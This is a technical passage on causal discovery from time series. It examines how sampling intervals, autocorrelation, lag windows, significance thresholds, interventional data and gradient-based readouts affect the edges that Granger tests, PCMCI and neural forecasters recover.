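In *Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing*, Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) simulated a smoothly varying series that drives another after a delay of about 50 samples. Granger tests could not detect the influence reliably with windows shorter than 50 lags. With a five-lag window, the test worked best when they kept only between one point in 10 and one in 50, which brought the delay inside the window. Choosing the right amount of thinning therefore requires knowing the delay.

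### Sampling too slowly

Thinning has a cost of its own. Suppose the instruments record the chain 1 → 2 → 3 only at every second step. Substituting x(t) = A x(t−1) + e(t) into itself gives

x(t) = A² x(t−2) + A e(t−1) + e(t)

Both noise terms are uncorrelated with x(t−2), so a wide linear bottleneck learns A² instead of A. The entry for 1 → 3 is now 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 because the influence has time to pass through series 2 between two measurements, and longer intervals make this distortion worse.

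| Interval between measurements | 1 → 2 (real) | 2 → 3 (real) | 1 → 3 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 steps | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 3 steps | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 4 steps | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

At sampling intervals of three steps or more, the indirect influence scores higher than both real edges, even when the series are standardised. A longer window doesn't help either, because the thinned series still follow a VAR with one lag, so the coefficients at all further lags are zero.

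The value 0.64 is arguably a correct estimate of a different effect. If someone raised series 1 while holding series 2 fixed only at the moments of measurement, series 3 would rise by the next measurement. The edge is false only in a graph of single steps. *TCD-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for causal discovery methods, similarly notes that a system can have feedback loops at one time scale and none at another, so it is not obvious which graph to call the true one.

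Many records contain averages or totals over each interval, such as monthly means. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) cites a 1976 result by Tiao and Wei that such aggregation can make a one-way influence look two-way. The effect is small in the chain. Averaging series 1 and 2 over pairs of steps and fitting one lag gives weights of 1.01 for 1 → 2 and −0.05 for the false edge 2 → 1, even with unlimited data. The false weight is negative because, for a given average of series 1, a high average of series 2 suggests that series 1 was higher in the first step of the pair than in the second, so its next values will probably be lower.

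Combining series with different sampling rates can cause larger errors. Alexandre and Finc (2026), in *Directed Brain–Body Graphs Across Timescales*, simulated 64 recordings of brain and body signals in which breathing drives heart rate. A VAR with all the signals on common time grids produced a false edge from heart rate to breathing in every recording. Their own method, which predicts each signal at a resolution close to its own sampling rate, produced the false edge in 4 per cent. When they interpolated all the signals to 50 values per second, the false edge returned every time. Interpolation fills the gap between two samples partly from the later one, so it can leak information about future values into a forecaster's inputs.

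### Effects within one sampling interval

Slow sampling also makes series appear to affect each other instantaneously. In the chain, a shock to series 1 at an unrecorded step affects both series 1 and series 2 by the next measurement. With measurements at every second step, the forecast errors therefore have a correlation of 0.26 between series 1 and 2 and 0.21 between series 2 and 3, although the original noises are independent.

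A lagged effect can even disappear and leave only a same-step correlation. Tank, Fox and Shojaie (2017), in *Identifiability and Estimation of Structural Vector Autoregressive Models*, give this example, where both noises have variance 1:

x_1(t) = 0.8 x_1(t−1) + 0.5 x_2(t−1) + e_1(t)

x_2(t) = −0.8 x_2(t−1) + e_2(t)

(The printed matrix has −0.5 in place of −0.8, but only −0.8 gives the reported results.) Over two steps, the influence of series 2 on series 1 is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0. A weight product computed from every second measurement would show no edges, while the forecast errors would have a correlation of −0.23. A method that allows same-step effects would probably report a same-step effect, although the system has none.

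In *One Thing Leads to Another*, a tutorial on causal discovery, Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) write that instantaneous effects are often a sign of slow sampling. The best remedy is to measure more frequently. If that is impossible, a forecaster needs help from another method, because it has no same-step inputs and may attribute their influence to the wrong lagged series. Wang and colleagues suggest taking the lagged graph from their transformer, adding every possible same-step edge, and passing the result to a method that can prune both lagged and same-step edges. *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets* (2020) presents one such method, PCMCI+, which extends PCMCI.

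### What slow data can still reveal

If the noise is Gaussian, data from every second step cannot even show which of the two series in the last example drives the other. Consider the system

x_1(t) = 0.8 x_1(t−1) + e_1(t)

x_2(t) = −0.43 x_1(t−1) − 0.8 x_2(t−1) + e_2(t)

with noise variances of 1.15 and 0.87. Series 1 now drives series 2, yet at every second step the covariances are the same as before, up to rounding.

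Each forecast error mixes the shocks from several steps. If the shocks are not Gaussian, the shape of the error's distribution helps to identify which shocks it contains and their weights. Tank, Fox and Shojaie prove that, when the sampling interval is known, this information is enough to determine both the lagged and the same-step effects in a system with one lag. Their proof requires the shocks to be independent, with asymmetric distributions that differ from series to series.

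Another approach works only with graphs. Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization*, use two rules for a system measured at every u-th step:

- The slow graph has an arrow from i to j if the true graph has a path of exactly u arrows from i to j.
- The slow graph has a same-step link between i and j if some series reaches both of them along paths of equal length, shorter than u.

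These rules can show that the edge from series 1 to series 3 is false in the chain with u = 2. Series 1 depends on its own past. If it also acted directly on series 3, its value at the unrecorded step would affect both series at the next recorded step, and their forecast errors would be correlated. The errors are uncorrelated, so the influence must be indirect. Checking the other possible graphs shows that only the true one fits, provided that effects along different paths do not cancel.

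The chain is an exception. Hyttinen and colleagues cite a proof by Danks and Plis that several graphs generally remain possible even with unlimited data and a known, small u. Finding even one that fits is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on all large cases. Hyttinen and colleagues' solver still handled sparse graphs of up to 65 series within an hour. An estimated slow graph usually contains errors, so it may not match any true graph. In that case, they look for the graph that conflicts least with the most reliable edges.

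Such a search is possible even when the sampling interval is unknown. Hyttinen and colleagues let their solver try a range of values of u at once, and *GRACE-C* (2022) addresses the same problem, in which many true graphs often fit the slow graph. *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables* (2023) uses later measurements instead. If series 2 passed on an influence at an unrecorded step, its next recorded value still carries information about that step, which can help distinguish a direct effect from an indirect one.

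None of these methods can be computed from a product of the weights alone. They also need the forecast errors, so the errors are worth saving along with the weights.

### Autocorrelation

Most real series are correlated with their own past. If a forecaster cannot use a target's own past, it gives weight to other series that carry traces of that past. In the chain, leaving each target's own past out of its inputs raises the weights of the two real edges from 0.80 to 1.02 and 1.21. It also produces false edges, the largest of which are 3 → 2 (0.17) and 2 → 1 (0.12). Setting the diagonal of the weight product to zero after training does not cause this, because the model could use each series' own past during training.

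Autocorrelation also makes chance correlations larger. If two independent series have 500 points each, and each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise, their sample correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.14, compared with 0.045 for white noise, because neighbouring points largely repeat one another. A standard correlation test at the 5 per cent level would give a significant result for about half of such pairs.

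PCMCI deals with this in two stages, which Runge, Nowack and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets*, describe. For each target, the first stage starts with every series at every lag. It drops the candidates that are uncorrelated with the target, then those that become independent of it given the strongest remaining candidate, then given the two strongest, and so on. Usually a short list of likely parents remains. The second stage tests each possible edge from x_j(t−τ) to x_i(t) by asking whether the two values are independent given

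- the likely parents of x_i(t), apart from x_j(t−τ) itself, and
- the likely parents of x_j(t−τ).

Conditioning on the target's parents is enough to rule out indirect influences and recorded common causes. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) explains that also conditioning on the driver's parents removes the driver's autocorrelation, so the test produces false positives only at the chosen rate. Runge and colleagues found too many false edges when they left out the driver's parents. Subtracting each series' lag-one autocorrelation beforehand did not solve the problem, but adding only the driver's strongest parent to the conditions often did, since that parent is typically the driver's own previous value.

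### The cost of long windows

A forecaster with many lags can adjust for all these pasts at once but needs a lot of data. Going from one lag to eight with ten series raises the number of candidate edges from 90 to 720, and each extra candidate is another chance for a false edge to get a high score.

The estimates also become less precise. With ten series and eight lags, each target has 80 inputs, including its own past. A recording of 150 points leaves 142 to predict, and even with uncorrelated inputs the standard errors are about 50 per cent larger than with only a few inputs. With 20 series, each target has 160 coefficients but still only 142 points, so least squares has no unique solution. Lade and colleagues included both sizes in their simulations, and these are hard tests for any method without a penalty or a selection step.

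Autocorrelation adds to the problem because neighbouring lags of one series are similar inputs. If each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise, the variance inflation factor is 5.3 for the newest and oldest lags in the window and 9.5 for those in between. The learned weights may then show the right edge but at the wrong lag.

Adding series to a Granger test can make it miss a real edge, as Runge and colleagues showed using 468 months of sea temperatures in the tropical Pacific and air temperatures over British Columbia. The Pacific is known to influence the Canadian temperatures, and not the other way round. A full Granger test with six lags found this edge and no reverse one. They then added an artificial series driven by the Pacific temperatures, and the test detected the real edge in only 53 per cent of simulated versions. Adding six more series, all unrelated to the first three,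 reduced the rate to 40 per cent. PCMCI's detection rate stayed above 80 per cent because its first stage discarded most of the irrelevant inputs.

Runge and colleagues recommend a generous maximum lag for PCMCI and expect little downside beyond longer computing time. Butler and colleagues, however, warn in their tutorial that irrelevant lags can hide real edges and add false ones. The more cautious advice is clearly right for a plain least-squares forecaster.

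### Choosing the lags

Information criteria are the traditional way to choose a window. They reward a good fit and charge for every coefficient. For a target with n usable points, m coefficients and a sum of squared errors RSS, the two most common are

AIC = n ln(RSS) + 2m

BIC = n ln(RSS) + m ln(n)

AIC and BIC each select the window with the lowest value. Both work well when the missing lag matters a great deal, as in the example with z, where a second lag reduces the error variance of y from 1.5 to 1. They can fail when a single series acts after a long delay. With ten series, extending the window from one lag to eight adds 70 coefficients per target, most of them useless. At 500 points, the longer window has a lower AIC only if it reduces the training error by more than 24 per cent, and a lower BIC only if it reduces the error by more than 58 per cent.

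The hierarchical penalty of Tank and colleagues chooses a separate window for every pair of series. It adds to the training error

λ Σ_j Σ_k ‖(W_:j^(k), …, W_:j^(K))‖

where W_:j^(k) contains the first-layer weights of series j at lag k, and K is the maximum lag. The weights at lag 1 appear in one of the nested groups, those at lag 2 in two, and those at lag K in all K. Training therefore tends to remove the longest lags first, and for each series j it leaves a cutoff beyond which all the weights are zero.

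Tank and colleagues compared this penalty with two others on Lorenz-96, using 20 series of 750 points each. The group penalty treats all the lags of a series as one block. The mixed penalty gives equal weight to a penalty on the whole block and a penalty on each lag separately. The table gives the average AUROC over five runs.

| Penalty | 5 lags | 10 lags | 20 lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.892 | 0.856 | 0.842 |
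| Mixed | 0.902 | 0.885 | 0.874 |
| Hierarchical | 0.945 | 0.935 | 0.943 |

Their conclusion that users can safely set the maximum lag high is too optimistic. In Lorenz-96, the rate of change depends only on the current state, so short lags are correct and a penalty on long lags is unlikely to cause errors. But the penalty on a series' weights would be eight times as large if it acted only at lag 8 as it would be if it acted at lag 1. The penalty strength λ also matters. On data from a VAR with three lags, λ = 0.037 gave almost the right lags and edges for the target they show, while λ = 0.01 gave some lag windows that were too long and some false edges.

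When delays may range from very short to very long, averaging the older values greatly reduces the number of inputs needed. In the method of Alexandre and Finc, the eight most recent windows each cover one time step, and each older window reaches twice as far back as the one before. With steps of 20 milliseconds, 14 averages cover about ten seconds, which would otherwise take 512 separate lags. However, averaging makes the timing of older influences less precise.

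### Combining scores over lags

The single score for each pair of series is usually the sum of the coefficients over lags, their largest absolute value or their norm. The table shows the average of each score for eight lags with uncorrelated inputs and a standard error of 0.045 per coefficient, which corresponds to about 500 time points.

| Rule | No effect | 0.3 at one lag | 0.1 at all eight lags | 0.5 and −0.5 at two lags |
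|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of the sum | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| Largest absolute value | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Norm | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.72 |

The signed sum works very well for an effect with the same sign at every lag, but it misses an effect that responds to changes, because the positive and negative weights cancel. Summing absolute values prevents this cancellation but also adds up the noise from every lag, so an absent edge scores 0.29. The largest absolute value works best for an effect at a single lag but poorly for one spread over many. The norm is never the best of the four in this table, but it separates every real effect from the absent one by a factor of at least 2.5, so it is a sensible default.

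Scores for absent edges grow with the number of lags under all four rules, so a threshold that suits a window of two lags will be too low for a window of eight. Wang and colleagues had a related problem when they kept every input whose share of the total gradient score exceeded 1 divided by the number of inputs. This rule became less accurate as the window grew, and keeping a fixed number of edges per target worked better.

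### Checking that a graph is stable

1. Write down the longest plausible delay before fitting anything. Knowledge of the system is the best guide. Otherwise, plot the correlation between each pair of series at increasing lags, and choose a window that includes the last clear peak.
2. Fit the forecaster with half that window, the full window and twice the window. Predict the same time points in every fit, so that only the window changes.
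3. Repeat the fits on every second and every third point, keeping the window the same length in seconds or months. Thinning also reduces the sample, so compare each result with a fit at the original rate on equally many points.
4. Combine the lags with the same rule in every fit, and keep the same number of edges, since the scale of the scores changes with the window.
5. Measure the agreement between two graphs with the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two graphs of ten edges with eight in common score 8/12, or 0.67. To see how much disagreement comes from noise alone, compare graphs from the two halves of the recording at one fixed setting. Alexandre and Finc required an index of at least 0.75 between halves and got 0.80 on average.
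6. Look at how individual edges change. If x → y vanishes when the window grows and z → y appears, x was probably standing in for an older value of z. If 1 → 3 grows relative to 1 → 2 and 2 → 3 as the interval increases, it is probably indirect. An edge that vanishes only after thinning may well be real, since slow sampling can cancel a lagged effect.
7. Check the correlations between forecast errors at each interval. If they weaken steadily as the interval shrinks towards the original one, even faster measurements would probably change the graph again.

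## Sample size and claims about interventional data

The two halves of a recording usually give different graphs, even if the window and sampling rate suit the system. Every learned weight contains some estimation error, so edges that do not exist still get positive scores. The size of these scores depends mainly on the number of time points, so comparing results from recordings of different lengths is risky. Such a comparison produced the most exciting early result for the weight product, which suggested that the readout improved greatly with interventional data (data from a system that someone is manipulating).

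### The noise floor

Ten independent series of white noise, each with variance 1, have 90 possible edges between them, none of them real. If a wide linear bottleneck with one lag is fitted to these series, each estimated coefficient still has a standard error of about 1/√T, or 0.08 for T = 150. A test at the 5 per cent level keeps every edge whose score exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so it keeps 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 false edges on average. The chance that it keeps none is 1 per cent.

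| | T = 150 | T = 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| Threshold of a 5 per cent test | 0.16 | 0.051 |
| Absent edges above that threshold | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Absent edges above a fixed threshold of 0.1 | 20 | 0.01 |
| Typical largest score among the 90 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Threshold with Bonferroni correction | 0.28 | 0.089 |
| Chance of detecting a real coefficient of 0.2 after correction | 16% | over 99.9% |

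Ten times as much data does not reduce the number of false edges from a 5 per cent test, because the threshold shrinks along with the errors. Neither system has any edges, but a fixed threshold of 0.1 gives about 20 for the short recording and none for the long one.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false edge below 5 per cent. At T = 150, it would miss five out of six real coefficients of 0.2. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the 90 p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05 × k/90, and keeps the k edges with the smallest p-values. If the tests are independent, on average at most 5 per cent of the reported edges are false. Some correction is even more important with eight lags, where an uncorrected test would pass 36 absent edges.

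AUROC needs no threshold, but it also depends on sample size. Suppose a real edge has coefficient a, and the estimates for it and for a non-edge have independent normal errors with standard error s. The chance that the real edge scores higher is

AUROC = p² + (1 − p)², where p = Φ(a / (s√2))

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a = 0.1, this gives 0.69 with 150 points, 0.80 with 300 and 0.99 with 1,500. Doubling the recording raises the AUROC by 0.11 without any change to the method or the system.

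The figure 1/√T can be too small for real data, because autocorrelation makes chance correlations larger. A VAR with enough lags removes most of this problem, because its forecast errors are close to white noise. But filtering, a common step in preparing brain recordings, can leave autocorrelation in the errors. In *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020), Cliff, Novelli and colleagues found that a standard version of the Granger test, set to a false positive rate of 5 per cent, had an actual rate of over 65 per cent on brain-imaging data.

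### Thresholds from shifted and resampled data

There is no simple formula for the noise floor of a forecaster with nonlinear layers, but one can measure it by training the same model on data without links between the series. Siggiridou, Koutlis and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Granger causality measures for constructing networks from multivariate time series*, use cyclic time shifts for this. Applied to a forecaster, the procedure is:

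1. Pick a random number w, much larger than the longest lag, and move the first w values of series j to its end. The series keeps its own behaviour but loses its timing relative to the others.
2. Retrain the forecaster and compute the score of j → i again.
3. Repeat this M times with different values of w.
4. Count the shifted scores that equal or exceed the original one. If there are b of them, the p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + M).

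Gravitational-wave astronomers use the same idea to judge whether two detectors have recorded a real event. If they slide one detector's record along the other's, any remaining coincidences are due to chance. Liang, Dyson and colleagues (2025), in *False positive control in time series coincidence detection*, prove that such tests control false positives in finite samples, under weak assumptions that allow dependence within each series. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, gives a conservative version that requires only one of the two series to be stationary. The test shifts that series by every step from −N to N and rejects independence at level α if the unshifted score is among the top α(N + 1). With N = 99 and α = 0.05, the score must be among the top five of 199. This guarantee halves the test's power compared with an approximate test that is valid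 for large N.

The number of shifts limits how small a p-value can be. To pass a Bonferroni correction for 90 edges, an edge needs at least 1,799 shifts, each with its own retrained model. This takes little time with least squares but may be impractical with a Mamba model. *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes* calculates the p-value as b/M, which can be exactly zero. With 20 surrogate datasets, an absent edge outscores all of them with probability 1/21, so about four of 90 absent edges would get a p-value of zero and pass any correction. Adding 1 to both b and M, as in step 4, prevents p-values of zero.

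It takes less computation to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the shifted scores and extrapolate. In *Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality*, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024) retrained their model on 50 shifted versions of a ten-series VAR. They refer to a three-sigma rule, but their formula sets the threshold at the mean plus two standard deviations. If the scores are absolute values of normal errors, about four of 90 absent edges exceed the two-sigma threshold, and fewer than one exceeds the three-sigma threshold. They illustrate the shifting with segments of 100 points cut from series of 500. Scores from such short segments are about √5 times as noisy as the original scores, so the threshold is too high. Cyclic shifts avoid this by keeping the full length.

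Correlated inputs cause the opposite error. Correlation between series j and the other inputs makes its weight hard to estimate, and shifting j removes that correlation. With 500 points and a correlation of 0.95 between two inputs, the standard error of a weight is 0.14, but it falls to 0.045 after one of them is shifted. A 5 per cent threshold calculated from the shifted data would be 0.09, and the estimated weight of an absent edge would exceed that in magnitude more than half the time.

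There are two good ways to avoid this problem. One is to shift the whole table of targets relative to the inputs, which preserves every correlation between inputs. The forecaster can then no longer use each target's own past to predict it, so the threshold tends to be too high and may exclude some real edges. The other is to resample blocks of consecutive time points, refit the model each time, and use the standard deviation of each entry of W_out W_in across refits as its standard error. This requires the signed entries, since absolute values stay above zero even when the edge is absent.

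Time shifts can also leave strongly periodic series partly aligned. *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework* therefore takes the Fourier transform of each series, randomizes the phases and transforms back, which keeps the strength of each frequency but not its timing. This raised the AUROC on three datasets by 3.7, 3.9 and 0.5 per cent, compared with 1.6, 2.3 and 0.3 per cent for time shifts. However, two unrelated series with the same seasonal cycle can look significantly linked when the comparison data have random phases, so removing the cycle first is safer.

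The threshold can matter as much as the method. Siggiridou and colleagues simulated 25 coupled chaotic series, with 48 real edges among 600 possible ones. With an uncorrected 5 per cent test, one measure based on a VAR made 92 mistakes, mostly false edges. Keeping only its 48 highest scores reduced the mistakes to 37. That cutoff depends on knowing the number of real edges, which nobody knows outside a simulation.

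A good final check is to run the whole procedure on simulated series that have the same length and autocorrelation as the real ones but no links between them, so that every edge it reports is false. *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing* (2019) used such empty networks to confirm that its method's false positive rate matched the chosen level.

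### Three kinds of intervention

An intervention on series i replaces or changes the equation that normally produces its values. Lade and colleagues compared three kinds:

- A clamp, written do(X_i = c), holds the series at a constant, so x_i(t) = c.
- Added noise keeps the usual equation and adds a random term, s·ε_i(t), to its result.
- Per-step random forcing discards the usual equation and draws a new random value at every step, so x_i(t) = s·ε_i(t).

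Here ε_i(t) is fresh noise and s sets its size. Random forcing is a real intervention, although Lade and colleagues call it non-standard. Eichler and Didelez (2012), in *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models*, define random interventions alongside clamps, which they call atomic interventions. According to *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025), given the manipulated variable's value, the other variables have the same distribution whether someone fixed that value or drew it at random. Randomised trials depend on the same principle.

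Interventions can settle questions that observation cannot. In the earlier example of a hidden common cause z, the edge from x to y has a false coefficient of 0.5. If someone sets x at random, x no longer depends on z, and the coefficient in the forced data is zero. But pooling the two kinds of data loses much of this benefit. With 500 ordinary time points and 100 forced ones in which x has the same variance, the pooled coefficient is still 0.42.

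Interventions also help to separate correlated inputs. Suppose a target has two inputs with a correlation of 0.99, and we have 500 time points. Adding 100 ordinary points would give each coefficient a standard error of 0.29. If one input is forced at random during those 100 points, without affecting the other, the standard error falls to 0.07. It was therefore reasonable to hope that interventional data would improve a readout.

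### Twelve out of twelve

Lade and colleagues trained the bottleneck and Lasso on observational data alone, then on observational and interventional data together, and compared the changes in AUROC. They tried 12 combinations of the number of series K and the length T, with 20 random seeds. The comparison favoured the bottleneck in all 12, with p below 10⁻⁵.

The comparison did not control for sample size. The observational set had T time points, while the combined set also had T_int points for an intervention on each of the K series, for a total of T + K·T_int. Any method that improves with more data could have scored higher on the combined set, even if it gained nothing from the interventions themselves.

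An invented example shows how large this effect can be. It has ten nearly uncorrelated series with variance 1, noise variance 1 and a real edge j → i with coefficient 0.3. The observational set has 150 points, and intervening on each of the ten series adds 30 points, so the combined set has 450. The table ignores the effect of each intervention on the other inputs. The last column divides the fitted coefficient by its standard error, which indicates how clearly the edge stands out from the noise.

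| Training data | Fitted coefficient | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ordinary points | 0.30 | 0.082 | 3.7 |
| 450 ordinary points | 0.30 | 0.047 | 6.4 |
| 150 ordinary, 300 clamped at 0 | 0.28 | 0.047 | 5.9 |
| 150 ordinary, 300 randomly forced with s = 3 | 0.29 | 0.044 | 6.5 |
| The same, without the points where series i is the forced one | 0.30 | 0.039 | 7.7 |

Increasing the number of ordinary points from 150 to 450 raises the ratio from 3.7 to 6.4, almost the same as the 6.5 from the randomly forced set. The forced set's higher ratio than 150 ordinary points is therefore weak evidence that interventional data helps.

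### The size-matched arm

To remove the flaw, Lade and colleagues added a control, an observational set with as many points as the combined one. Compared with this larger set, interventions raised the bottleneck's AUROC by only 0.03 to 0.05 at K = 10, 20 and 30. With 15 seeds, the gain was still statistically significant (p < 10⁻⁴).

The gap between the bottleneck and Lasso stayed much larger, at 0.21 for K = 10, but mostly because Lasso got worse. Its AUROC fell by 0.19 when interventional data replaced ordinary data, which is about nine tenths of the gap. If a paired comparison reports only the difference between two methods, readers can't tell whether one improved or the other got worse.

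Lade and colleagues are inconsistent about how much of the original advantage came from sample size. In the abstract, they attribute roughly 60 per cent to it. In the body, they call the bottleneck's remaining gain "a small fraction" of the original effect and attribute the rest to the amount of data. If the remaining gain of 0.03 to 0.05 were 40 per cent of the original, the original would have been about 0.08 to 0.13. They do not report the original gain, so neither description can be checked. The size-matched figures are more useful because they don't depend on it.

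Running more seeds could not have revealed the problem, because the combined set is larger whichever seed is used. An early version of the experiment used five seeds and the next used 20, and both found the same effect. Suppose the extra data alone raises the AUROC by 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.04 between seeds. A t-test would give a p-value of about 0.03 with five seeds and about 0.000002 with 20. The additional runs give stronger evidence that the two sets' scores differ, but don't help explain why.

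### Clamps, noise and corrupted targets

The original interventions were all per-step random forcing. When Lade and colleagues replaced it with the other two kinds, the advantage almost vanished:

| Intervention | Significant settings | Mean gap in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp, do(X_i = c) | 3 of 12 | +0.002 |
| Added noise | 6 of 12 | +0.008 |

Chance would usually produce fewer than three significant results out of 12 at the 5 per cent level, but a gap of 0.002 changes the ranking in only one of every 500 comparisons between a real edge and a non-edge. The gap is apparently the bottleneck's advantage over Lasso, as in the original experiment. If so, clamps could still be useful, since both methods could have gained equally from them.

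The size of an intervention matters as well as its kind. A series clamped at its mean does not vary, so those points give no information about its influence on other series, and in the invented example they are less informative than ordinary data. A clamp far from the mean can provide about as much information as strong random forcing. Lade and colleagues do not report c and s, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the kind of intervention. Their advice to write down the intervention scheme before running the experiment is sound, and the scheme should include both values.

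While series i is randomly forced, its value x_i(t) is independent of the past of every series, but the forecaster still trains to predict it from that past. These corrupted targets pull the weights into series i towards zero and add noise to them. Clamping series i also cuts it off from its usual causes, but the constant value adds no fresh noise at each step.

The corruption is avoidable because whoever ran the intervention knows which series was controlled and when. The analysis can leave those rows out when fitting that series' own equation and still use them when fitting the equations for the others. In the invented example, this raises the ratio from 6.5 to 7.7, so random forcing becomes clearly better than the same amount of ordinary data.

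Lade and colleagues then applied the size-matched protocol to PCMCI and two-series Granger tests, with ten seeds. The bottleneck gained 0.026 to 0.054 from random forcing. Two-series Granger gained 0.040 at K = 20 and 0.095 at K = 30, so at least at K = 30 the classical test gained more than the bottleneck did at any size. They give no figure for PCMCI but count it among the methods that handle the corruption, and only Lasso failed. This is strong evidence that learned weights have no special ability to extract causal information from interventions. The earlier experiments could not have shown that a classical causal method also benefits, because they compared the bottleneck only with methods designed for prediction.

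They argue that Lasso fails because it fits a separate regression for each target, so a target's corrupted rows directly affect its regression. The bottleneck shares its weights among all the targets. Since only one series is controlled at a time, the other targets still determine most of what the hidden units learn.

This can be only part of the explanation. A wide linear bottleneck trained to convergence has the same coefficients as a separate least-squares regression for each target, so sharing protects it only if it is narrow, stops training early or is otherwise constrained. Two-series Granger tests also treat each target separately, yet they gained. Lasso's penalty may be part of the cause. Corrupted rows make the targets harder to predict, so tuning may select a stronger penalty, which sets the coefficients of weak but real edges to exactly zero, the same as those of absent edges.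 Results for ordinary least squares under the same protocol would help show whether the penalty contributes.

### Two advantages that survived

Lade and colleagues still defend some findings, including the bottleneck's tolerance of corrupted targets, which they present as a result about reliability rather than causal discovery. This tolerance could be useful where sensors occasionally produce random values at unknown times. If the faulty rows are known, removing them is simpler.

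Extra observational data also improved the bottleneck more than Lasso. In size-matched comparisons at K = 20 and 30, the bottleneck's gain in AUROC was larger by about 0.07. This is a modest advantage where more observations are easy to collect. But a larger gain does not make the bottleneck the better method at any given sample size. Tuned Lasso usually recovers the graph better from observational data, and a method that starts with a lower score has more room to improve.

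### Interventions on real cells

Simulations may also overstate how well existing methods use interventional data. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) tested causal discovery methods on gene activity in single cells, using experiments that reduced the activity of one gene at a time. The data are not time series, but the question is the same. Methods that used the interventional data did no better than methods that used only observational data, although they had done better on synthetic benchmarks.

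Unequal sample size cannot explain this result, because the interventional methods had more data and still did not perform better. In one of the two datasets, 10,691 of the 162,751 cells are observational, so the interventional methods had access to about 15 times as much data. Chevalley and colleagues attribute the result partly to scaling, since many of the methods did not work well with so many genes and cells.

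Later methods were more successful. *The CausalBench challenge* (2023) reports that several entries to a public competition improved steadily as they received more interventional data. If the total number of cells also rose, a comparison with that total held fixed would be needed to show how much of the improvement came from the interventions.

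## Reading gradients or removing inputs instead

The weight product leaves out everything between a forecaster's first and last layers. A more direct approach is to change the past values given to the trained model and measure how much its predictions change. This accounts for gates, attention and nonlinear layers, because they are all part of the model being tested. Using a method of this kind, Wang and colleagues conclude that transformers trained only to forecast do recover causal graphs, nearly the opposite of what Lade and colleagues concluded from weights.

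### Squared derivatives

A ReLU network that computes |x| as relu(x) + relu(−x) has a weight product of 0, although its prediction depends entirely on x. Its derivative is 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative, so averaging the derivative over a series that is symmetric around zero also gives 0. Squaring the derivative at each time point before averaging gives 1, which reveals the edge from x to the prediction.

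*A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework* explains that absolute values let influences of either sign count, but its printed formula sums the predictions over time before differentiating. An implementation needs to take the absolute value of the derivative at each time point before summing. Otherwise, the positive and negative derivatives of |x| will cancel and it will score 0.

In a linear bottleneck, the derivatives are the entries of W_out W_in, so the derivatives and the weight product give the same edges, including the false ones that appear when the bottleneck is too narrow. Computing derivatives is useful only when the forecaster is nonlinear or has layers not included in the product.

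### Penalising the Jacobian

An ordinary forecaster gives small derivatives to useless inputs, just as it gives them small weights. Zhou and colleagues push these derivatives towards zero during training:

1. Train one network to predict all the series together. They use a multilayer perceptron with shortcut connections.
2. At each training step, calculate the Jacobian J, the table of derivatives of every prediction with respect to every past value. Add λ times its size to the squared error.
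3. After training, use the entries of J as edge scores, one for each pair of series and each lag.

The size of J can be measured as the sum of the absolute values of its entries or the sum of their squares. In a linear forecaster, J is the coefficient matrix, so penalizing the absolute values gives Lasso and penalizing the squares gives ridge regression. The squared penalty should therefore shrink false edges without removing them, and need a threshold afterwards.

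The squared version takes much less computation. Training obtains derivatives with a backward pass, which differentiates one number with respect to all the inputs, so a full Jacobian for K series takes K passes. Zhou and colleagues instead draw a random vector v of length 1 and differentiate the single number v·x̂. Averaged over v, the squared length of that gradient equals the sum of the squared entries of J divided by K, and the factor 1/K can be absorbed into λ. With batches of 100 time points, one random vector per step worked almost as well as the exact calculation.

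GCD, a gradient method from July 2025, applies an absolute-value penalty to a plain ReLU network with one hidden layer. On Lorenz-96 with 40 series of 1,000 points, it reached an AUROC of 1.000 at F = 10 and 0.997 at the more chaotic F = 40. The penalised first-layer weights of Tank and colleagues scored nearly as high in the same comparison, at 0.995 and 0.972.

GCD did much worse on DREAM4, a set of simulated gene networks with 100 genes and 210 time points. Its AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.78. Only about 2 per cent of the possible edges are real, so even a good ranking has mostly false edges near the top. The area under the precision-recall curve was between 0.07 and 0.14, compared with about 0.02 for random guessing.

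Results on industrial data varied just as widely. Several of these studies report F1, which combines precision (the share of reported edges that are real) and recall (the share of real edges reported) into 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). GCD reached an F1 of 0.85 on a distillation column with eight variables but 0.31 on a chemical plant with 31 variables, where about two thirds of its reported edges were false. It still had the best F1 of the eight methods tested on both datasets.

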